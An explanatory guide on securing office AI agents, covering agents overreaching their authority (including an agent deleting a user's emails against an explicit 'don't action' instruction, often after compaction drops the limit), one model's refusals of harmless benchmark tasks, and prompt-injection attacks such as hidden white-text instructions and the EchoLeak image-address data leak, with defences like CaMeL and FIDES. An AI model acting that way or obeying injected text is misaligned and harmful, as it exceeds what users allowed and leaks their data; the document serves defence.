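- A mail filter acts on messages that have not arrived yet. Claude's connector includes a `create_filter` tool. A filter that archives everything from Northgate would hide the supplier's next three reminders, and it would keep working after the clerk disconnected the agent. Forwarding is harder to set up in Gmail, which requires the receiving address to confirm first. In Outlook, Microsoft warns that the permission to change mailbox settings lets an application create rules that forward or redirect mail.
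- An edit to a live spreadsheet can set off other work. If a colleague pays every invoice marked "approved" at four o'clock, an agent that changes one cell from "queried" to "approved" at half past three has done more than any email to the supplier could.

A drafting-only rule therefore needs a version for each kind of action. Documents have a fairly close equivalent to the drafts folder. According to Smith, Google's Docs server lets an agent write in suggestion mode, which leaves its changes for a person to accept. For the spreadsheet, the firm could have the agent put its proposed changes in a separate sheet for the clerk to copy across. Calendar events are more awkward, but the agent can create an event without guests and leave the clerk to add them.

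### Separating drafting from release

The simplest way to keep an agent to drafting is to give it a credential that cannot send. A firm that uses Outlook can grant `Mail.ReadWrite` and withhold `Mail.Send`, and the clerk can keep using the usual drafts folder. A firm that uses Gmail can grant `gmail.readonly`, have the agent write the reply in its conversation with the clerk, and let the clerk paste it into Gmail. Pasting takes the clerk a few seconds per email, and this setup doesn't require a new scope.

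The scope `gmail.insert` may offer another route in Gmail. It lets software add messages to a mailbox and, according to Google's release notes, software has been able to label such messages `DRAFT` since 2015. A developer would have to check that Gmail then lets the clerk edit and send the message normally. However, the software can also add a message labelled `SENT` that nobody sent, so the sent folder would no longer be reliable evidence of what the firm had told its suppliers.

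A firm that handles more mail could build a separate service to release drafts:

1. The agent reads the supplier's email with a `gmail.readonly` token and places its proposed reply in a queue.
2. The queue stores a copy that the agent cannot change, and shows the clerk the recipients, text and attachments.
3. The clerk approves the copy, using a login that the agent cannot reach.
4. A small program with no AI model in it sends exactly that copy, using a token that has only `gmail.send`.

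The agent can then read mail but not send it, and the sending program can send mail but not read it. Storing a copy also solves the problem that Gmail drafts can be replaced. The arrangement protects the firm only if the sending program refuses to send anything without an approval, so the firm has to secure that program at least as carefully as the agent. The firm may also have to consult Google, because Smith describes the definitions in the 2027 terms as broad, covering connectors and proxies. A program that sends an agent's text might fall under them even if a person approves each message.

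Limits on recipients reduce the damage when an email goes out by mistake. Administrators of Google's and Microsoft's mail systems can restrict which addresses an account can write to. If the firm applied such a limit to the clerk's own account, the clerk could not answer a new supplier. The limit works better when the agent has its own account, as Google's Gemini Agents do according to *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026). The firm could then let the agent write only to colleagues, who would pass on anything meant for a supplier. A list of approved suppliers would be more convenient, but the agent could still promise Northgate a payment that the firm doesn't owe.

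The last check is moderation on the mail server. Microsoft's Exchange can hold messages that match a rule until a moderator approves them, and Google's system can quarantine outgoing mail for an administrator to review. This check applies to any message that passes through the firm's mail server, whichever tool or token was used to send it. If the agent uses the clerk's account, though, the server can't easily tell its messages from the clerk's, and the moderator would have to review both. Giving the agent a separate account avoids that. The firm also has to choose a moderator whose mailbox the agent doesn't work in, because Exchange sends approval requests by email and the agent might otherwise be able to approve its own messages.

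## How often do agents exceed their instructions when nobody attacks them?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting emails without waiting. Yue's messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer it was working on.

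The same workflow had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so Yue had some reason to trust it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue admitted that moving from that small inbox to the full one was a "rookie mistake".

Yue's account involves no attacker. The agent overreached, meaning it took an action its principal had not authorised. An action can be overreach even if it does no harm, as when an agent that was told to wait deletes only junk.

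### How an instruction can drop out of a long conversation

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email the agent reads uses up part of it. When the conversation nears the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the original conversation and continues from the summary.

Suppose the clerk types "suggest which old supplier emails we can delete, but don't delete any yet". The agent reads 400 emails and its context window fills up. The summary says that the task is to clear out old supplier emails, that 60 look safe to delete and that 200 remain unread, but it omits "don't delete any yet". The model then works from this summary, which makes deleting the emails look like the task.

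When an agent's session is compacted into a summary, the summary seems more likely to omit limits than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before compaction. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that this is because models keep the information required to continue the task, and the limits aren't required for that.

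In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Yue's case. They gave an agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox, tools to read and delete emails, and an instruction not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

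The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also change the task itself to deleting emails.

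Chen (2026) tested this more directly in *Governance Decay*, giving seven models workplace rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was in full view. After compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, they broke the rules in 30% of runs, ranging from none for one model to 59% for two others. Chen also edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so ordinary products may lose fewer rules.

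These experiments show that compaction can erase a limit and that agents then do what the limit forbade. Yue's explanation of what happened in her inbox is likely but unproven, because her screenshot shows the agent's commands but not the summary it was working from. Even if she is right, compaction explains only why the agent tried to delete the emails, and it succeeded because its access to the mailbox allowed deletion.

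Where the clerk puts a rule can affect whether the agent keeps following it. Many products have a field for permanent instructions, which the software may add to the conversation again each time instead of summarising them. When Chen put rules in a protected message of this kind, compaction did not increase violations, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the same rules were ordinary user instructions. A clerk who wants "draft only" to last should therefore put it in the permanent instructions, after checking that the product preserves them.

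### A benchmark for staying within authority

Yue's case shows that overreach can happen to an expert, but not how often it happens. The most detailed attempt to measure the frequency is AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) published in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

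Each task has what the researchers call an authorisation contract, with three parts. A contract for the clerk's agent might look like this:

- **Instruction:** "Draft replies to this morning's supplier emails."
- **Completion criteria:** the drafts folder contains a reply that answers each supplier's question.
- **Out-of-authorisation actions:** sending a reply, or changing the status of an invoice.

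The contract lets a judge score a run separately on whether the agent finished the task and whether it overreached. In one run, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completed the task by finding the correct fix, but it overreached by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The agents worked in a simulated environment with fake services. The researchers left the forbidden actions possible to see what agents do when nothing blocks them, and made sure the agents could finish every task without overreaching. A second model played the user. It replied only when an agent contacted it, and refused if the agent proposed something forbidden.

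Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. They ran each model at both settings on 286 tasks in each of three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and manages its context, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

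The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Overreach rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No significant difference |
| Task completed or not completed | 19.1% and 19.7% | Almost the same |
| Overreach would or would not cause direct harm | 17.9% and 20.8% | No significant difference |
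| Malicious text or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% | Significantly higher under ordinary pressure |
| Agent consulted the user before completion or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | Significant, but only an association |

The overall rate stayed flat as reasoning effort increased, but the rates for individual models moved in opposite directions. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A firm therefore can't assume that a setting sold as "more thorough" will also make an agent stay within its instructions more often.

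The completion result matters because people usually judge an agent by its output. A clerk who finds a good reply in the drafts folder learns very little about whether the agent also archived the supplier's earlier complaint.

The researchers compared harmful with harmless overreach using 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in the stakes. The agents may have been slightly more careful when direct harm was possible, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Over a third of all the overreach occurred in tasks with no direct harm, and a safety test that checks only for damage would have missed those cases.

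Another 87 pairs compared malicious text, such as a hidden command in a document, with ordinary pressure. Ordinary pressure includes vague instructions, an urgent item next to the ones the agent is working on, and an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. The clerk's agent, for example, might see a second overdue invoice, which nobody asked it to deal with, in the same email thread. A firm that removed every attack would still have most of the problem that AuthorizationBench measures. Malicious text is still a separate danger, and a determined attacker can be much more effective than a fixed set of test messages.

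### Does asking first prevent overreach?

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of runs, and they overreached less often in those runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This does not show that consulting the user caused the lower rate, because agents may do so more often on tasks where the limit is easy to see, and they would probably have respected those limits anyway.

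Agents also often asked questions too late. In 313 of the runs with overreach, the agent asked the user at least one question, but in 214 of these it had already overreached before asking the first. For example, an agent might archive a thread and then ask whether the clerk would like a summary. A firm that counts how often its agent asks questions would record this as good behaviour.

The simulated user was also more reliable than a real office worker would be. It always answered, knew exactly what it wanted, and had instructions to refuse every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy person may approve one. If asking does prevent overreach, the benefit in an office will depend on how the person responds.

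### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

The researchers built every task around a known failure and added a pressure that might cause it again, so an office can't take the headline figure to mean that one in five of its own tasks will go wrong. Malicious text appeared in 118 of the 286 tasks. Many ordinary requests, such as finding the date of an invoice, give an agent far fewer opportunities to overreach. A firm that withholds permission to send or delete also prevents some of the failures that were possible in the test.

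Other features of the test could make the figure too low. The judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overreach in some other way without being counted. Runs were limited to about five minutes, which is too short for the kind of session in which Yue's agent lost its instruction. Repeated use also gives an agent more chances to overreach. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every model and harness, the agent overreached at least once in 24% of the combinations.

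AuthorizationBench is most useful for comparing systems under the same conditions. It also shows that overreach is common enough to be worth testing for. The rate in a particular office could be much lower, and a firm can learn its own rate only by comparing its agent's actions with what staff asked for.

### What coding agents do with a vague request

Coding agents offer more evidence, because they have had broad access to files for longer than most office agents. In one test, three of four agents deleted the only copy of the passwords for a live system after a user asked them to tidy a folder. The passwords were in an old-looking file called `.env.old`, alongside some rubbish and some project files. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

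The example comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), in which Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran 500 such scenarios across four coding products and six models, about 7,500 runs in all. A program checked each run for specific forbidden actions. A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs and found that the program had missed nothing, but about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were false alarms.

The study's most useful experiment varied the wording of the request. It used 76 tasks, each in two versions that were identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model GLM-4.6 never overreached when the statement was present, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Removing the statement raised the rates for two other models from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

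This suggests that much overreach happens because the agent has to guess what it is allowed to do. A clerk can therefore write "change nothing in the invoice folder" instead of assuming the agent knows not to. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. When the researchers also varied the files, distractions and phrasing across the larger set of scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

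The harness made an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness that the researchers describe as asking before it continues. On this evidence, a firm might choose OpenHands for its caution.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reversed that ranking. Agents overreached in 19.5% of its 10,000 runs. OpenHands was the worst of the four harnesses, with a rate of 36%, rising to 42.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness explained 56% of the variation between combinations of harness and model, while the model explained only 21%.

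SNARE's 19.5% and AuthorizationBench's 19.2% are close only by coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. SNARE counted any file that an agent unexpectedly added or deleted, including changes a user might have welcomed. It also added pressure to the requests and concentrated its runs on the kinds of scenario that had already produced overreach. SNARE therefore describes its result as a measure of how often the behaviour could be provoked, not how common it is.

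AuthorizationBench found almost no difference between harnesses on average, with rates from 18.1% (OpenHands) to 19.7%. Together, the studies show that the harness can matter a great deal, but they do not identify a safe one. A firm should test the exact combination of model, harness and settings it plans to use, and retest it when any of them changes.

### What users complain about

Users' own reports show which failures bother people outside a laboratory. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts about AI agents on the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. Six of these concern the limits of an agent's authority, including these three:

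- In 498 descriptions (7.5%), the agent acted outside the scope of the task.
- In 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential step without asking.
- In 81 (1.2%), it asked for permission or input when it should have carried on.

A further 863 (13.0%) described an agent ignoring an explicit instruction.

Complaints that an agent failed to ask outnumber complaints that it asked too much by more than three to one. But people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, so this ratio doesn't show that agents ask too rarely. The counts also can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents without incident. Most of the posts come from communities of programmers and hobbyists, so work like the clerk's hardly appears.

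Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents to check how well the posts reflect experience. They described failures from the list and asked participants whether each had happened to them. The categories people complained about most on Reddit were not the ones participants had experienced most. The posts are good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but not of how often.

The survey also found that people expected the most serious failures, including failing to ask before a consequential step, to be the hardest to notice. If that is right, complaints will understate such failures, because users can't report failures they don't notice. Participants most often said they would prevent a repeat by changing the agent's instructions. That is the easiest remedy to apply, but compaction can erase the new instructions.

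### Will better models solve this?

Complaints about agents not following instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% of the failures reported on Reddit in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. But part of the fall may reflect a rise in complaints about agents continuing to run without making progress, because the figures are shares of all complaints.

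Models also differ widely on the same tasks, so developers can presumably make the worse ones better. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, each task came with three rules against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of these rules when it summarised its work, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached less than half as often as GLM 5.3 when both ran at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

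Better software can help without changing the main model. Wang and colleagues added a small second model that copied users' limits into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list preserved over 90% of the limits, while ordinary summaries in the same tests preserved 12% or less.

Skill at a task and staying within its limits appear to be separate, which is the strongest evidence against relying on better models. Across AuthorizationBench's 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, task completion rates did not correlate with overreach rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, yet GLM 5.3 overreached in 24% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%. Extra reasoning made one model better and another worse. The gains on ordinary measures of ability that most announcements of new models report are therefore a poor guide to overreach.

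Agents also sometimes overreach because they lack information. If the clerk writes "sort out the Northgate invoice", the agent can't tell from the instruction alone whether it may mark the invoice as approved. A more capable model may guess better or notice that it needs to ask. But the answer depends on what the clerk wants and what the firm allows, and the agent may have no way to find out without asking.

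None of these studies establishes how fast agents are improving. AuthorizationBench tested only one model from each developer, so it doesn't compare one generation with the next. It also didn't test Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6's 27.7% in Claude Code and Sonnet 5's 17.9% average in AuthorizationBench aren't comparable, because the tasks and scoring were different.

Better models will probably make overreach rarer, but that may not be enough for an office that uses an agent all day. If the clerk's agent handles 40 supplier emails a day and overreaches on 1% of them, a far lower rate than any combination achieved in AuthorizationBench, it will still overreach about twice a week. If its credential permits sending, some of those replies could reach suppliers before anyone at the firm reads them.

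## How can an email or document misdirect an agent?

A clerk tells an agent to deal with the morning's supplier queries. In one email, a supplier asks when the firm will pay an overdue invoice. Below the question, in white text on a white background, is a request for any AI assistant to look up the firm's price agreements and send them to another address. The clerk can't see this text, but the agent can read it. The agent treats the request as part of the job, finds the agreements in the shared folder and sends them. Gmail accepts the call because the agent uses the clerk's token, which is genuine and covers sending.

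This is a prompt injection. A stranger chooses the action and the agent carries it out with the clerk's access, unlike cases where an agent overreaches with no attacker involved. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

The attack works because models follow instructions in text but can't reliably identify whose instructions they should follow. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in emails and web pages, and some put markers around outside text. These measures reduce the chance that an attack works but don't eliminate it.

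An attacker can misdirect an agent without hidden text. Suppliers often ask a firm to resend a statement, correct an address or use a new bank account from next month, so an attacker's request can look routine to both a filter and a person skimming the inbox.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into software a computer can run, and could name a file where it should save debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

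The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer told the compiler to write the debugging notes to the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own permission, and no way to keep them separate. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records.

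The clerk's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier can't open the price agreements, but the agent can, so if it follows a request in the supplier's email, it does so with access the supplier doesn't have.

The problem is harder to fix in an agent than in Tymshare's compiler. Customers could influence which file the compiler used only by supplying a name, whereas an agent may treat any sentence it reads as a new instruction. Engineers could also find the faulty step in the compiler's code, but no single line of code determines whose instructions a model follows.

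### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. The clerk's agent meets all three conditions if it can read the mailbox, open suppliers' emails and send replies. Removing any one of them stops the attack, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the model or no way to get the data out.

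Tools that let data out can be hard to spot. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A vendor can close such a gap in its own product, but it can't protect users who combine tools from several companies. A clerk who adds a web-browsing connector to an agent that reads mail may unknowingly complete the dangerous combination.

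An email can also cost the firm money without any data leaving it, for example by causing the agent to mark an invoice as approved. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third property to include changing anything as well as communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session (one continuous conversation). An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, so a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide another reliable check.

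The firm therefore has to choose what the clerk's agent will do without.

| What the firm removes | How the agent then works | What the clerk loses | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads only mail from colleagues | Help with suppliers' emails, which are most of the job | Write from a colleague's hacked account |
| Private data | The clerk pastes in one email, and the agent can't open the mailbox or the invoices | Answers that depend on the firm's records | Make the reply false or embarrassing |
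| Outward effects | It reads everything but can't send, share, edit live files or load web addresses | Automatic replies and updates | Put false information in a draft |

The last option suits an accounts clerk best, because the agent can still compare a supplier's complaint with the invoice and draft a useful reply. The clerk then has to send each reply and make each spreadsheet change. Meta would also let such an agent send to trusted recipients without asking. That would save the clerk time when emailing colleagues, but a hacked supplier account could be on the trusted list.

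A draft can still do harm if it contains an attacker's bank details and the clerk sends it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a design can fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

Starting a new session helps only if the malicious text doesn't carry over. Suppose an agent reads supplier emails in one session and copies their main points into a shared spreadsheet. An agent that opens the spreadsheet in the next session may read the attacker's words there, even if it has no access to the inbox.

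### EchoLeak: data theft without a send button

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, leak confidential data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which went roughly like this:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message looked like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
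2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot looked for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's own information.
3. Copilot followed the instructions in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which delivered the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything and might have noticed only a broken image.

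Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a rule against sending would not have helped. The attack also got past Microsoft's removal of outside links and its limits on where images could come from, because each safeguard blocked the obvious version but not a variation.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

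EchoLeak does not seem to be the first known prompt injection that attackers could use to extract data from a product in real use, though Reddy and Gujral describe it that way. Willison lists similar flaws that researchers had found in ChatGPT, Slack and other products since April 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot itself, which also began with an email and which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack needed the user to click a link, but EchoLeak did not, so careful behaviour by the employee would not have prevented it.

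Other assistants have had the same weakness. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, let an attacker use a crafted email to extract inbox data through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature if the user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a firm monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. In June 2026, Microsoft announced another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Microsoft classed it as command injection, a broader category than prompt injection.

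### How often do injections succeed now?

The best current models resist standard attacks far better than older ones. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models for *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In their version, one agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialised agents. They paired each ordinary task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 949 combinations per model. They added no defences, so the agents relied on the models' own training.

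The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks well. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1% but completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

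GPT-5.5's result is the most encouraging, because it completed 87% of the ordinary tasks and resisted every attack. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can study a product and keep rewording the message. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as general immunity, and cite large tests in which every leading model sometimes failed against adaptive attackers. Malicious text also led recent models to overreach in some AuthorizationBench runs.

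The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate of each one. If every malicious email had a separate 1.5% chance of success, an attacker could send 50 of them at almost no cost and have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison similarly argues that the 95% detection rate advertised for some commercial filters is too low for security software.

### Planning before the agent reads the email

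A developer can instead design the agent so that its security does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison proposed one such design in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planning model has the tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools, so a malicious email can't make it send anything.

The pattern does not stop a malicious email from changing the data that the agent's plan uses. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's message. The quarantined model has to extract that address, and a malicious email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan the clerk asked for but sends the invoice to the wrong person.

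CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this by recording where each piece of data came from. Its capabilities, which are related to Hardy's, are tags attached to data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record a value's source and who may read it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) works through a short email task, and the same steps apply to the clerk's invoice.

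Suppose the firm lets its agent send routine documents. The clerk types, "Send Northgate the invoice they asked for in their last email, to the address they gave." An attacker who got into a Northgate mailbox wrote that email. It contains the attacker's address and a hidden request for the firm's price agreements.

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email. It writes a short program:

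```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Northgate Paper")
details = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the invoice number and the delivery address",
    email, output=InvoiceRequest)
invoice = get_invoice(details.number)
send_email(recipient=details.address, attachment=invoice)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI model in it, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside the firm.
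3. The quarantined model reads the email. It can return only an invoice number and an address, and it has no tools with which to act on the request for price agreements. The program has no step that fetches price agreements, and nothing in the email can add one.
4. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email.
5. The interpreter fetches the invoice and tags it with the people who may read it, in this case the firm's staff and Northgate's known contacts.
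6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy. The address came from an untrusted email and isn't among Northgate's known contacts, so the interpreter stops the call or asks the clerk to approve it.

If the address had belonged to a known contact, the software would have sent the invoice without asking the clerk. The clerk only has to decide about the unusual address, and the software can show why it is unusual.

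*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a firm allows email at all, an injected instruction can put sensitive data in a plausible message. Unlike a general block, CaMeL's checks can allow one email and refuse another from the same account, depending on where the contents and the address came from.

### FIDES and permitted readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft in which the planning model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the model only a label such as "body of email 1". The model can pass the text to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the text, FIDES treats all of the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

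FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of information. Suppose the clerk and Northgate may read an invoice, while the clerk and the firm's manager may read a price agreement. Only the clerk may read both documents, so FIDES would block the agent from sending Northgate an email that draws on both.

Sometimes the planning model must learn something from an email before it can choose the next step. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether the supplier is asking about an unpaid invoice, and return only yes or no. An attacker might force the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to send the price agreements.

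In AgentDojo tests using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when the checks were off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. But the checks made the ordinary agent much less useful, because they blocked most of its later actions once it had read one untrusted email. On tasks involving email, calendars and files, it completed 75% without checks and 37% with them, while FIDES completed 59% with them.

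### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in its original results, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and found that turning on its data checks nearly halved the number it completed. They compared it with their own system, RANDORI, whose checks are always on. The table also includes FIDES on the banking tasks, although FIDES used a much older model.

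| System and model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | None |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | None in 231 completed runs |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | Not applicable | 75.0% | 2 in 432 runs |

With so few tasks, the margins of error for CaMeL and RANDORI are about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. RANDORI's lead over CaMeL without checks could easily be due to chance. Its lead over CaMeL with checks is larger, but 16 banking tasks are weak evidence for an office that mostly handles email.

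RANDORI tests its program on made-up data until the program works, and only then runs it on the user's real accounts. The planning model can also decide, before any outside text could influence it, that the program may trust a particular piece of outside data, such as the contents of a file the user has named. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, task completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

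They also found ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL tagged only the values that a program had changed, so a program could reveal whether a bank balance was above a certain level by skipping a step. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that, for the language in which RANDORI runs, the tracking misses no such leak, except for what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The guarantee does not cover data that the planning model treats as trusted.

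Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan in advance, because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of planning in advance on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's data checks turned off. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

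Better models may not recover the tasks that an agent fails because of data checks. Garby and colleagues tried CaMeL with two models, and it completed exactly 37.5% of the banking tasks with each. They attribute this to restrictions that make many of the tasks impossible. For example, if policy forbids paying an account number that came from an email, even a better model can't make that payment without breaking the policy.

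A firm also has to write the policies and update them. If they are too strict, the agent will keep asking for approval, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests start to approve everything. These systems are mainly for developers to build into products, so a clerk can't add CaMeL to an existing agent. But the firm can ask a vendor whether its agent plans before reading untrusted text and whether it checks where a recipient's address came from.

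### Where the protection runs out

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, so passing work between agents can undo that protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three connected agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the first then put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated that request as an instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

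The clerk's agent could make the same mistake by pasting a supplier's words into a request to a payments agent. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

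Agents that write their own computer commands may be harder to protect. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on such an agent and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The researchers limit this conclusion to their adaptation, which left out CaMeL's separate models, but it is still a reason to doubt a product advertised as having "CaMeL-style" protection if the vendor doesn't say which parts of CaMeL it includes.

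Data tracking can't help when the user tells the agent to obey a document. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent followed it, as the user had asked. The same case is among CaMeL's stated limitations.

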